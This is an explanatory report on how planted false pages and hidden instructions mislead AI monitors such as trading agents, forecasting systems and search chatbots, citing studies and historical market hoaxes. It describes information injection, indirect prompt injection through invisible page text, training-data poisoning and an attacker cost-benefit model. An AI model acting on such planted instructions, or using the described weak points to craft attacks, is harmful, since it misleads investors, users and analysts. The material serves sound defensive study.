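# Planting content to mislead AI systems that monitor public information

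## Automated monitors and the ways planted content reaches them

An automated monitor is software that reads public sources, continuously or on request, and turns them into an alert, an answer, a forecast or an action. Most of the newer ones rely on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read and write language. A language model has no knowledge of events after its training, so the monitor searches an archive or the web and gives the model the pages it finds, a step called retrieval. Retrieval makes the monitor useful for current events, but also dependent on pages that strangers wrote. Planted content is text or images that someone publishes to change what an automated monitor concludes.

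Trading agents are the monitors that act most directly. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated account, and told them an agent may place orders "without your direct input on each transaction". For the experiments in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) built a typical agent with 130 lines of code around a single call to a small, cheap language model. The agent receives a stock's price, some technical indicators, the state of the account and a block of news text. It returns an order to buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss.

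A forecasting system estimates how likely a future event is. The AIA Forecaster is one of the leading systems. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) rebuilt it from its published description so they could attack it. Ten agents search the news separately, running up to six searches each, and each makes a forecast. A supervising model then reads the ten forecasts, looks for disagreements, and runs up to three more searches. It replaces the average of the ten forecasts with its own figure only if its confidence is high.

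The most familiar monitor is a chatbot with web search. When ChatGPT uses an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the user's question into one or more narrower queries and sends those to the provider, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* states that any website can choose to appear in ChatGPT search.

Intelligence agencies run similar tools. The CIA's OSIRIS summarises open-source material (information that anyone can obtain or buy) and answers analysts' questions about it. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it. Ewbank (2024), a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation, stressed in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that OSIRIS does not write analytic products and only helps a specialist make sense of the material.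 According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, deputy director Michael Ellis later said that the CIA had recently produced its first fully autonomous intelligence report, but that people would keep making the important decisions.

### One false report in five steps

These systems differ in purpose, but they share a sequence of collecting, ranking, reading, judging and acting. Suppose someone invents a report that a fire has closed a battery maker's main factory, and publishes it on a website that looks like a trade journal. A trading agent follows the company's shares, and a forecasting system has to estimate whether the company will meet its delivery target. A chatbot user asks whether the company is in trouble, and an intelligence tool tracks battery supplies.

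Automated monitors get their material from crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages into an archive, and from commercial news feeds. Lu and Zhang (2026) note in *The Corroboration Illusion* that the large news crawlers take in tens of thousands of domains without vetting them. Zhang and Stadie add that the indices behind commercial search services include paid press releases and low-reputation outlets alongside the major publishers. An archive often records whatever publisher and date a page declares, even if they are plainly wrong. Lu and Zhang gathered 17.4 million articles whose stated publication dates ran from 1995 to 2029, so they used the time of the crawler's visit instead. The factory report can therefore enter the archive with a false date and another publisher's name.

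Next the monitor has to choose a handful of pages from millions. Lu and Zhang's forecaster, which follows a widely used design, writes five search queries, retrieves the closest matches, has a language model rate each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and keeps the highest-rated few. No step checks whether an article is true. An article written about this exact factory fire is more relevant to the question than honest background coverage of the battery industry, and planted articles received an average rating of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for ordinary ones. Zhang and Stadie found that systems with many agents and many queries pick up a planted article far more often than a system that searches once, but the article then makes up a smaller part of what each agent reads, about one passage in 22 instead of one in five.

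At the reading step, the language model receives the chosen text, the question and the operator's instructions as one stream of input. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces many of these applications' security weaknesses to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The text may also include comments, labels and invisible elements that a browser never displays to a visitor. Some monitors condense the articles first. Lu and Zhang's forecaster turns them into bullet points, and a poor summary could reduce "an unfamiliar website reports a fire" to "fire closes factory".

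Judging a report means deciding how much weight to give it. The model cannot call the factory to check, and its training data contains nothing about last night. When Zhang and Stadie showed single passages to four models and asked whether each was fabricated, the models flagged 98 percent of the fabrications but also 46 percent of the genuine news. An operator who discarded everything flagged would lose nearly half of the real coverage.

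The publisher's name did not help either. Lu and Zhang labeled the same articles as coming from major news agencies or obscure websites, and the forecasts moved by almost the same amount. Wang and Saxena, however, found that their trading agent responded strongly to cues inside the text, such as a named source or a breaking news tag. The two studies used different models and tasks, but their results are compatible if a model gives weight to how a report sounds and very little to where it came from.

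The last step is to act. The trading agent sells, the forecast drops, the chatbot tells its user about the fire, and the intelligence tool includes it in an analyst's morning summary. This step can go wrong even when earlier steps have produced a warning. In 29 percent of the runs in which Zhang and Stadie gave the AIA Forecaster a fabricated article, the supervisor's written reasoning included a warning that the event rested on a single wire report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor is allowed to overrule the average only when its confidence is high, and it rarely did, so the warning usually appeared in the explanation without affecting the forecast.

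A planted page has to get through every step to change a decision, so the step it passes least often limits how many decisions it can change. If the search shows the model the page in one run out of five, the page can change at most one decision in five, even if the model always accepts it. Zhang and Stadie therefore measure exposure, the share of runs in which a planted page reaches the text the model reads, separately from the reversal rate, the share of initially opposed forecasts that switch to support the planted claim.

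Where researchers insert planted content also affects which stages of a system they test. Wang and Saxena put false items directly into the agent's news text, which tests how the agent judges and acts on them. Lu and Zhang added articles to an archive and let the system search it, as did Zhang and Stadie in some runs, which also tests how the system ranks articles. In all three studies the researchers collected the material themselves, so none of the studies shows how often a working crawler would have picked up the articles.

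### The attacker who can only publish

The three studies assume nearly the same attacker, one deliberately limited to publishing text where a monitor may collect it. The attacker cannot see the model, its instructions, the search queries or the search results, and gets no feedback from the system. In Wang and Saxena's version, the attacker's only resource is a public account on a platform such as X.

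Although weak, Zhang and Stadie's attacker knows the exact question that the system will have to answer. That is a fair assumption for a prediction market, which posts its questions publicly, and for a well-known stock, but much less fair for an intelligence tool, because an outsider can only guess what an analyst will ask.

Stronger attackers have more access or more credibility. Someone who can query the system can try different wordings and keep the one that works. Someone who knows which search software it uses can tune a page to rank highly, and much of the earlier research assumed this kind of knowledge. An attacker with write access to the archive itself, such as a company's internal document store, can add content directly instead of relying on the system to collect it. An attacker who hijacks a trusted account gains its reputation. In 2013, one false post from the Associated Press's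 hijacked Twitter account sent US share prices down within minutes.

Wang and Saxena exclude such takeovers and call their results a lower bound for an attacker capable of one. That is reasonable as far as credibility is concerned. But their experiments also assume that the false item has reached the agent, so the same figures are closer to an upper bound for someone with an ordinary account, whose posts the news feed may never pick up.

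### False claims, hidden instructions and poisoned training data

Planted content can work in three ways. One is information injection, which means publishing a false claim that a system accepts as evidence, without giving the system any instruction. The invented factory fire is an example.

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions to a language model inside a page that it will read. For example, a shop might use invisible text on a product page to instruct any AI system that summarises the page to recommend the product.

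Training-data poisoning means planting text so that it enters a model's training data. Some publishers distribute training datasets as lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker could buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

Definitions of prompt injection vary. NIST defines indirect prompt injection by an attacker's control over any outside resource that a model takes in while running, which is broad enough to include the factory fire report. Wang and Saxena reserve the term for text that targets the model's instructions. Their narrower definition is more useful because the remedies differ. An order to disregard the user's goal doesn't belong in a news article, so a developer can train a model to ignore it or build a filter to remove it. But the trading agent is supposed to read and act on reports of fires. In Wang and Saxena's tests, false news changed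 the agent's decisions several times as often as attempts to override its instructions did.

Training-data poisoning takes effect later than the false report but can last longer. The false report affects a monitor on the day somebody searches for it, and the effect can end when the archive drops the page. Poisoned text that is used in training becomes part of the model and can influence answers in every product built on it, long after the original page has gone. However, the attacker has to wait for that training and cannot know whether the developer's filters will remove the text first. The same page can mislead a chatbot that retrieves it this week and poison next year's training data if a crawler saves it.

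### How misleading software differs from misleading people

Unlike a hoax aimed at people, the factory report can work without any human readers, as long as one crawler visits the site and one search ranks it highly. The people who receive the monitor's answer seldom check its sources, so they usually don't see how shabby the website looks. Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent in the 2026 Digital News Report, a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets that the University of Oxford published. Only 4 percent regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

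Human readers also disagree with one another, which dampens the effect of a rumour, but software may disagree less. Wang and Saxena argue that thousands of trading agents read the same feeds under nearly identical instructions, so one post could push many accounts into the same trade at once. The underlying reason, according to Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind in *AI Agent Traps*, is that agents built on similar models and training data are likely to respond alike. They describe how a fabricated financial report could start a wave of selling in which each agent reacts to the others' trades. They compare this with the Flash Crash of 2010, when one large automated sell order set off a chain reaction among high-speed trading programs. They class such group effects among the more theoretical threats, which they expect to emerge as the number of agents grows.

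Wang and Saxena point out that a trading desk in 2013 had about three minutes to question the false Associated Press post, whereas an AI agent takes its position on its own, and the simplest agents do so almost at once. More elaborate agents, which make many calls to a model, take minutes per decision, according to the same paper. Some services still include a human check. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says that customers review each trade before it goes through unless they switch approvals off, and it still lists trading around the clock as "coming soon". But a customer who approves a sale on a phone may not look for a second report of the fire.

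### Planting, accident and honest error

A monitor can make the same mistake when nobody is trying to mislead it. Lu and Zhang saw this in runs where they had added nothing. Their forecaster made badly wrong predictions after reading genuine coverage of a reported apology letter from President Zelensky to President Trump, and of a media deal between the broadcaster ESPN and the American football league. They suggest that the model treats any evidence on the topic as strong evidence. Old news can also mislead a monitor. For example, a true report of a factory fire in 2019 could resurface without its date. Both OpenAI and Robinhood warn users that their systems may rely on outdated information.

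A forecaster must respond to fresh news to be useful, so some change in its forecasts is desirable. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments, a genuine article in the same position changed the forecast about a third as often as the fabricated one.

Planted content differs from accidental error in the publisher's purpose, which the text itself rarely reveals. An invented report of a fire and a reporter's honest mistake about one can be identical word for word. Evidence of intent comes from other facts, such as who registered the website, whether several linked sites published the story at once, and whether somebody sold shares in the affected company an hour earlier. An accident is good evidence of how a monitor behaves when it reads something false, but no evidence that anyone is exploiting the weakness. A network of invented news sites that no monitor ever cites is evidence of an attempt that had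 no result. Hoaxes written for human readers are harder to classify, because their writers meant to deceive but may never have considered that a trading program would sell on the story.

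## Who gains from misleading a monitor, and what it costs them

Publishing a false report costs very little, but the attacker gains only if several other things go right. A simple estimate of the expected gain multiplies the chance that a monitor reads the page, the chance that it follows what it reads, and the value to the attacker of the changed decision. It then subtracts the cost of publishing and the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught times what getting caught would cost:

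expected gain = (chance of being read × chance of being followed × value of the changed decision) − publishing cost − expected penalty

Suppose the attacker who invented the factory fire has borrowed and sold $20,000 of the battery maker's shares, hoping to buy them back for less (a short sale). There is a 20 percent chance that trading agents read the report and a 60 percent chance that they sell if they do. Their selling would push the price down by 2 percent, earning the attacker $400, so the expected return is 0.2 × 0.6 × $400, or $48. A website and a few articles cost $30. If there is also a 1 percent chance of a prosecution that costs $50,000, the expected penalty is $500, and the attacker loses $482 on average. An attacker who feels certain of not getting caught would expect to make $18.

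With a short position of $500,000, the same report has an expected profit of $670 if nothing else changes. But a large short position opened just before a hoax is one of the first things an investigator would look for, so the expected penalty probably rises too. Language models have made fabricated articles cheaper, which by itself only reduces the $30 cost. The savings matter more if the attacker spends them on fifty websites, which raises the chance that a monitor reads one.

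An attacker who misleads a trading agent earns money only by already holding a position when the agent's order moves the price. In Wang and Saxena's experiments, each false item led the agent to commit about $16,000, but if the agent buys, that money goes to whoever sells it the shares. Wang and Saxena give the example of an attacker who profits by selling a stock short before planting bad news. The attacker in their experiments could not do this, because they assume one with no capital and no access to a broker.

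How far an order moves the price depends on the market. If a $16,000 purchase lifts the price of a heavily traded stock by a thousandth of a percent, someone who owns $20,000 of the stock gains 20 cents. In a small company whose shares change hands a few times an hour, the same order might lift the price by 3 percent, for a gain of $600. Thin markets, those with few buyers and sellers, are therefore the most exposed. But the attacker has to sell to the same few buyers, which pushes the price back down. If a thousand agents reacted the same way, their combined $16 million of orders could move much larger stocks.

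### Traders

James Alan Craig, a Scottish trader, made almost no money from false tweets that sharply lowered two companies' share prices. According to the US stock market regulator, the SEC (2015), he set up Twitter accounts in January 2013 that imitated two well-known securities research firms, Muddy Waters and Citron Research. He used the fake Muddy Waters account to claim that the technology company Audience was under investigation, and its shares fell 28 percent before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. The next day he made a similar claim about Sarepta Therapeutics, whose shares fell 16 percent. Both prices recovered once the fraud came to light.

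Craig tried to buy shares after the price fell and sell them when it recovered. The Department of Justice alleged in its criminal case that he bought 300 Audience shares through his girlfriend's account on the day of the tweets and another 100 the next day, then sold all 400. He made $97 in total from both companies because he waited too long to place each trade, according to the SEC's *Court Enters Final Judgment Against James Alan Craig* (2019). Shareholders lost more than $1.6 million, according to court documents cited in The Independent's *Scottish stock market trader 'cost shareholders £1m with fake tweets'*.

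He correctly predicted how the market would react but still failed, because the price had to move at the right time and he held very few shares. He also misjudged the penalty. In later tweets under other aliases, he wrote that the SEC would struggle to identify who had written the false tweets.

### Bettors and the sources that settle their bets

A prediction market sells contracts that typically pay $1 each if a stated event happens. Someone must then decide whether it happened, a step called settlement. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a wrong decision changes who receives the money, which gives bettors a direct reason to manipulate settlement.

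Event contracts offer an attacker much better expected returns than stocks do. Suppose a bettor buys 10,000 contracts at 3 cents each, and each pays $1 if the deciding source records that an event happened. The event will not happen, but the bettor has a 5 percent chance of getting the source to record it anyway. The stake is $300 and the expected payout is $500, so the expected profit is $200 before other costs and penalties. Winning contracts pay in full without a buyer, so the bettor doesn't have to sell in a thin market. If one source decides the bet, no other coverage can offset the false entry, whereas a forecasting system may read it alongside twenty accurate articles. The hard part is getting the false entry into that source.

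In November 2025, someone edited a map of the front lines in Ukraine to show a Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad that had not happened, 404 Media reported in *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, publishes the map, and the prediction market Polymarket used it to settle bets on battles. The edit coincided with the settlement of a bet on the city's capture, and the false advance then disappeared from the map. Bettors had put $1.3 million into that market, and some stood to make a profit of as much as 33,000 percent, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. At those odds, a bettor with about a 1 in 330 chance of getting the map changed would break even, ignoring costs and penalties.

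The institute has confirmed much less than the headlines suggest. Its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) apologised for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" made on the night of November 15–16, US Eastern time, but did not mention betting. 404 Media reported that the false advance was on the map before 10:48 UTC on November 15, many hours earlier, so it is uncertain whether the edit came before the payout. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired a staff member, but the institute did not confirm this. None of these accounts contains evidence that whoever changed the map had placed a bet.

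The institute told 404 Media that it had never agreed to its maps being used for betting and strongly objected. It had built the map for officials and journalists, and had no reason to protect every edit as if $1.3 million depended on it. It has since added a note to the map that shows when edits are under way and when the day's version is final.

Bettors can also pressure a source from outside. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. Bettors had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under Polymarket's rules an intercepted missile did not count. Fabian (2026) recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* that strangers began asking him to change his report to describe an interception. One of them altered a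 screenshot of an email exchange so that Fabian appeared to promise the correction, and the forgery circulated on X. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Someone else threatened Fabian's life and wrote that he was about to make them lose $900,000.

Fabian kept the report as it was and went to the police, but he told the Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the threats had frightened him enough to at least consider a revision. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. The forged email is the part of this case closest to planted content. A monitor that read X that week could have found what looked like confirmation from Fabian himself that the missile had not got through.

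A sensor can be a single source too. Polymarket reportedly settled bets on the temperature in Paris using one weather station near Charles de Gaulle airport. On April 6, 2026, the station's reading jumped by 4°C in twelve minutes while other instruments showed no similar change, and one bettor made almost €30,000, according to Euronews (2026). A second jump followed later that month. The French weather service filed a complaint about possible tampering. Online stories about a hair dryer remain rumours, and nobody had established the cause when the reports appeared in late April.

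No AI system is known to have read a false page in any of these three cases. They are evidence that people have a motive to mislead a monitor, and that changing one deciding source is much easier than misleading a system that weighs many. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, describes a similar weakness in short-term bets on the price of Bitcoin. Researchers found signs that traders had moved the price during the brief window that settled the bet. A market can also settle wrongly when nobody has tampered with its source. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* describes a market that paid out on "yes" although public evidence showed that the agreement in question had not yet happened. In markets where people vote on the outcome, some voters may hold bets on it.

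Developers are now testing language models to settle prediction-market bets. A model that did this by searching the news would be an automated monitor whose answers determine who gets paid. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a system from Chainlink Labs that settled 99.7 percent of sports questions correctly but only 84 to 85 percent of those on politics and cryptocurrency. Another, built for the settlement service UMA, reached about 90 percent accuracy at a cost of half a cent per question. These figures don't measure how the systems would handle a planted page.

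### Companies that write for machine readers

Companies can lawfully influence automated monitors through their choice of words. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied whether US companies write their annual and quarterly reports differently when they expect software to read them. They counted internet addresses that downloaded reports in large batches from the SEC's public archive as machine readers. These downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, or from 39 to 78 percent of all downloads, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

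Companies that expected more machine readers produced reports that software could process more easily, for example with properly labelled tables. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between reports) in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Other downloads had no meaningful relationship with machine readability. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that such formatting is harmless and even welcome, because it helps software read the report correctly.

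Cao and colleagues used the publication date of a word list to distinguish companies that adjusted their tone for machines from those that simply wrote more cheerfully. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and it became a leading tool for software that scores the tone of company reports. Analysts had long relied on a general psychological dictionary from Harvard. A company that wanted a better score from the newer software would start avoiding the words on the 2011 list, but would have no new reason to avoid words that only the Harvard dictionary counts as negative.

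Until 2010, companies with many machine downloads and those with few followed parallel trends in their use of the newly listed words. Afterwards the first group reduced its use of those words compared with the second, but there was no similar change for the Harvard words. The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of machine downloads was associated with a drop of 0.1 percentage points in negative words as a share of all words, or about 50 words in a 50,000-word report. A similar change followed in 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that scores tone without a fixed word list. Managers of companies with more machine readers also sounded more positive and excited on calls with investors, according to voice-analysis software.

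Differences between companies fit the expected-gain estimate well. Companies that would soon need outside financing, and so had more to gain from a high share price, cut more negative words, while those at greater risk of lawsuits cut fewer. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the hedge fund Man Group, which uses AI to trade, took coaching on which words to avoid.

The study shows that publishers adapt to automated readers once they know how those readers score text, even when the benefit per document is slight. These adaptations involved no false statements, and the study does not establish that any investor's software reached a wrong conclusion. Companies that want a chatbot to recommend their products have the same motive to adapt, with fewer legal constraints, since a product page is not a regulated filing.

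### Governments, campaigns and activists

The value of a changed decision to a political actor is harder to measure in money. A government may want foreign chatbots to repeat its account of a war, as the pro-Russian websites of the Pravda network do, or a rival's analysts to misjudge its intentions. It can publish for years without a measurable return, and its employees at home have little to fear from a foreign court. A low chance of success therefore deters a government less than it deters a trader.

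A chatbot's false answer about an opponent could help a political campaign in the weeks before a vote but has almost no value afterward, so planting text for a future model's training data makes little sense late in a race. A campaign probably most fears the scandal that would follow if a reporter traced the planted text back to it.

An activist may only want a company's share price to fall, or the publicity that follows. Such an attacker doesn't need a short position, so no broker has a record that could help investigators identify them. Without that record, the motive is also hard to establish. A forged press release about the French construction company Vinci, sent out in November 2016, could have come from a trader or an opponent of the company. Bloomberg, which published the release's contents, said in 2021 that the perpetrator had still not been found (Euronews, 2021).

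### What the law adds to the cost

Bloomberg was penalized over the Vinci hoax, although it had made no money from it. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court of appeal in such matters, gives a timeline in its ruling *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024). At 16:05 on November 22, Bloomberg's Paris desk for urgent financial news received an email, supposedly from Vinci, announcing accounting irregularities and the dismissal of the chief financial officer. One minute and four seconds later, the desk began sending the news to Bloomberg's terminals, the screens that professional traders use. Vinci's shares fell 18.28 percent. The desk started deleting and correcting its reports at 16:14, but investors who had sold after reading them lost €6.5 million.

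The journalists had not read all 590 words of the release or looked at the sender's address. The web domain was not Vinci's, and the company's real website carried no such announcement. France's financial regulator fined Bloomberg €5 million in 2019. An appeal court cut the fine to €3 million in 2021, partly because Bloomberg had corrected itself quickly, and the Cour de cassation upheld the lower fine in 2024.

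The regulator relied on the EU Market Abuse Regulation. Article 12 defines market manipulation to include spreading false or misleading information that is likely to set the price of a financial instrument, such as a share, at an artificial level, if the person knew or should have known that the information was false. Article 21 gives journalists some protection by requiring courts to take press freedom and the profession's own rules into account, unless the journalist profits from the report or intends to mislead the market. Bloomberg argued that journalists who acted in good faith and gained nothing should never face a penalty, but the court held that they can if they ignored their profession's rules on checking facts.

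In the expected-gain estimate, the fine lowers the chance that the next forgery gets through, because it gave news agencies a reason to check, but it did not change the forger's costs. The "should have known" test might also apply to a company whose software sends unchecked alerts to traders, because the test does not depend on profit or intent, though the French court did not consider that question.

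US law focuses more on the person who deceives. The SEC charged Craig under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and its Rule 10b-5, which prohibit deception in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. US courts require proof that the defendant intended to deceive or was at least reckless, so it would be much harder to bring a case against someone who relayed false information honestly but carelessly, as Bloomberg did. Craig settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the allegations, paid $217 (his profit plus interest), and accepted a permanent ban on further violations. That penalty alone is hardly a deterrent, but the criminal charges were a far more serious risk.

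Neither the EU nor the US law requires the liar to trade. An activist who owns no shares can break EU law with a false report about a listed company, and can break US law if the deception is connected closely enough with other people's trading. But both laws apply only when a security or another financial instrument is involved. They do not cover a planted page that changes a chatbot's answer about a candidate, a forecaster's estimate of a war or an analyst's morning summary if the page has no bearing on the price of any such instrument.

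Prediction markets fall partly into this gap, but US prosecutors have brought a case under other laws. In April 2026 they charged a soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with using classified information to bet on US operations in Venezuela. The charges include three counts under the Commodity Exchange Act and one of wire fraud, and prosecutors say he made about $409,881, according to The Block's *DOJ arrests US soldier accused of using secret intel*. He is accused of using true information, not of planting false content. But the Act also prohibits deception in connection with the contracts it covers, so a bettor who forged a news report could plausibly face similar charges.

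Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that the weather service in the Paris case filed a complaint under computer-crime law for tampering with an automated data-processing system. That law may cover heating a sensor, but it is poorly suited to someone who publishes a false article on their own website and waits for a crawler to collect it. Defamation law can help a company or candidate named in the article, but a false report of a battle or a disease outbreak may name nobody who could sue.

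## False headlines that moved markets

Journalists and economists have reconstructed several false reports that moved markets, some minute by minute. The four most useful cases date from 2008, 2013, 2025 and 2026. Only the 2013 report was demonstrably meant to deceive. The others, which were accidents or unexplained rumours, are still relevant because a false report passes through the same crawlers, news services and traders whether or not anyone planted it.

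### United Airlines, 2008

In December 2002 the parent company of United Airlines filed for bankruptcy protection, and the Chicago Tribune published an article about it. United left bankruptcy in 2006, but the article stayed in an online database that the Tribune shared with its sister newspapers, including the South Florida Sun-Sentinel.

At about 1:00 am Eastern time on Sunday, September 7, 2008, one person opened the old article on the Sun-Sentinel's website. The business pages had so few readers at that hour that this single visit probably put the article in a box of most-viewed stories, according to the publisher's statement in domain-b's *Tribune blames Google for confusion over old UA report* (2008). *Update on United Airlines story*, by Google product manager Cohen (2008), gives the timeline that followed. Google's crawler copied the business page at 1:17 and found no link to the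 article. At 1:36 it found the new link, and it followed it 19 seconds later. The article had no date of its own, but the page displayed "September 7, 2008" above it, so Google News indexed it as new. The first reader arrived from Google News three minutes later.

The two companies blamed each other. Tribune said that Google's crawler had visited the same article on September 2 and 3 and apparently treated it as old. Google pointed to the new date and new link on the newspaper's site. Both complaints have some merit, because a most-viewed box ranks articles by clicks regardless of age, and the crawler treated a new link in that box as a sign of a new article.

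About 33 hours later, on Monday morning, an employee of Income Securities Advisors, a Florida investment newsletter, searched Google for "bankruptcy" and "2008", as the firm did routinely. The newsletter's president told ABC7 New York that the United article was the top result. The employee posted a short summary to Bloomberg's terminals, which carry items from outside firms alongside Bloomberg's own news. A careful reader could have noticed that the article was old, because it gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at about $12.

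Most accounts put the posting at 10:53 am, though the newsletter's president said 10:43. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traced the share price in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*. The shares stood at $11.85 at 10:53, began to drop steeply at around 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00, about 76 percent below Friday's close.

According to CJR's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008), Bloomberg's own journalists had sent out headlines about the falling price at 10:59 without giving a reason. At 11:06 they reported United's denial, and within about a minute Nasdaq halted trading, with the price back up to about $8. Moments after the halt, Bloomberg News sent a headline, citing the Tribune, that mistakenly said United had filed for bankruptcy. If the shares had still been trading, that headline would have looked like confirmation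 from a second source. Carvalho and colleagues date the denial headline to 11:16, so the order of events around the halt is less certain than the prices.

Trading resumed at 12:30 pm at about $11.25, and the shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2 percent. Nasdaq let the earlier trades stand, so anyone who had sold near $3 took a loss.

### How long the damage lasted

After the correction, United's shares should have returned to the price they would have had without the false report. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that price from three things that normally moved the stock: the US stock market, an index of airline shares and the price of oil. They fitted this equation to prices at 15-minute intervals from March 3 to September 5, 2008:

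United's return = constant + a × market return + b × airline return + c × oil return + unexplained part

Each return is the percentage gain over one interval, minus the interest on a safe short-term asset. The numbers a, b and c measure how strongly United's share price usually responded to the market, airline shares and oil. If a 2 percent rise was expected from those three factors and United fell by 3 percent, the unexplained part would be minus 5 percentage points. The economists then entered the actual movements of all three from September 8 onward and set the unexplained part to zero. That gave them the path United's price would probably have followed without the false report.

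The real price stayed below that path for about a week, catching up only in the seventh trading session. It was more than two standard errors too low until the end of the third session (a standard error is the typical size of the equation's prediction errors). During the first week, excluding September 8, the gap averaged 19 percent and peaked at 25 percent.

Carvalho and colleagues looked for a reason but found none. If the shares had become hard to trade, the gap between buying and selling prices should have stayed wide, but it was close to normal by the next day. If investors had come to distrust all information about United, the price should have swung more than usual in the following days, but it did not. The economists also added a measure of the health of US banks to the equation, because the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed a week after the false report, but the estimated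 path hardly changed.

The equation explained only about 40 percent of the variation in United's returns, so unrelated bad news about the company could account for some of the gap. But from September 16 to 24 the real price differed from the estimate by an average of just 0.3 percent, which would be unlikely if the equation were badly wrong. The false report probably did lasting damage, but how much is uncertain.

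Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways also fell that morning, by between 25.6 and 31.8 percent at their lowest points. Carvalho and colleagues found that the effect on these airlines lasted for days too, but Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper (2012), in *Sell the rumour, buy the fact?*, found that other airlines' shares recovered within two hours while United's remained depressed for four days. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Marshall and colleagues averaged across whole industry groups, while Carvalho and colleagues followed four large carriers individually. Either way, a monitor that treated United's share price as evidence of the company's health would have kept receiving a false signal after every news service had corrected the story.

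### The hijacked Associated Press account, 2013

At 1:07:50 pm Eastern time on April 23, 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell from 14,698 to 14,556 between 1:07 and 1:10, according to *Tweeting Triggers Turmoil* (2013). The broader S&P 500 briefly fell about 0.9 percent, a loss in value that Fox Business's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack* put at $136.5 billion. Oil also fell, while gold and the dollar rose. The AP quickly announced that the post was false, and the Dow had regained its losses by 1:17.

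The post was certainly planted deliberately, since somebody had to steal access to the account and write it. US prosecutors blame the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported President Bashar al-Assad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* lists a hoax about a terrorist attack among the charges against two of the group's members. Both men were still at large when a grand jury indicted them in 2018, The Washington Times (2018) reported, so no court has tried the case. The alleged motive was political, and the announced charges do not include trading on the post.

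The US futures regulator looked for people who had profited. It examined trades in 28 futures contracts in the five minutes before and after the hijacking, according to a news article that News Sniffer archived. A week after the crash, one of its commissioners said in *Meltdown Moments* (Chilton, 2013) that high-speed traders had probably profited from both the fall and the recovery. He was arguing for tighter regulation, not reporting a finding of the investigation.

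### Did programs read the post?

Trading programs could have read the tweet. Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) described services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that scored how positive or negative individual words in news articles were. A trading program could add up the scores and trade on the total. Since 2009 the software company Streambase had also let high-speed trading firms feed tweets into their programs. A sentence that mentioned the White House, bombs and an injured president would have received a very negative score.

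In *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, the journalist Rogow (2013) went further and wrote that a program searching for keywords had set off the selling. He suggested that the program might have belonged to a small firm, and a programmer told him that any computer science graduate could have written it in less than a day. But Rogow also reported that regulators had not identified the firm, so his claim seems to rest on what people in the industry considered likely.

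His stronger evidence concerns firms that stayed out of the crash. Their programs compared the post with other verified sources, the movement of the wider market and the location of related tweets. When none of these confirmed the post, the programs stopped trading. So some programs did read the post, but this does not establish that a program was the first to sell.

Eric Hunsader, head of the market research firm Nanex, told Fortune that high-frequency firms, which trade in fractions of a second, did not react until 15 seconds after the post. Most trading programs respond within milliseconds, so he concluded that people made the first sales and that programs that follow price movements then joined the selling.

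Fifteen seconds is a long time for a program that receives posts directly, but not for one that waits to see whether other accounts repeat the news. A trader could also read one sentence and press a button in that time. Hunsader timed the high-frequency firms, so his figure is weak evidence about the small, slower firm that Rogow had in mind. To settle the question, an investigator would need each firm's orders and a record of what its software received and when. The academic article *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* also concludes that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make causal claims difficult.

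According to both accounts, programs that follow prices made the fall worse. Such a program doesn't need to read a false report to react to it, because it sells when others sell, whether the first seller is a frightened person, a keyword program or an AI agent.

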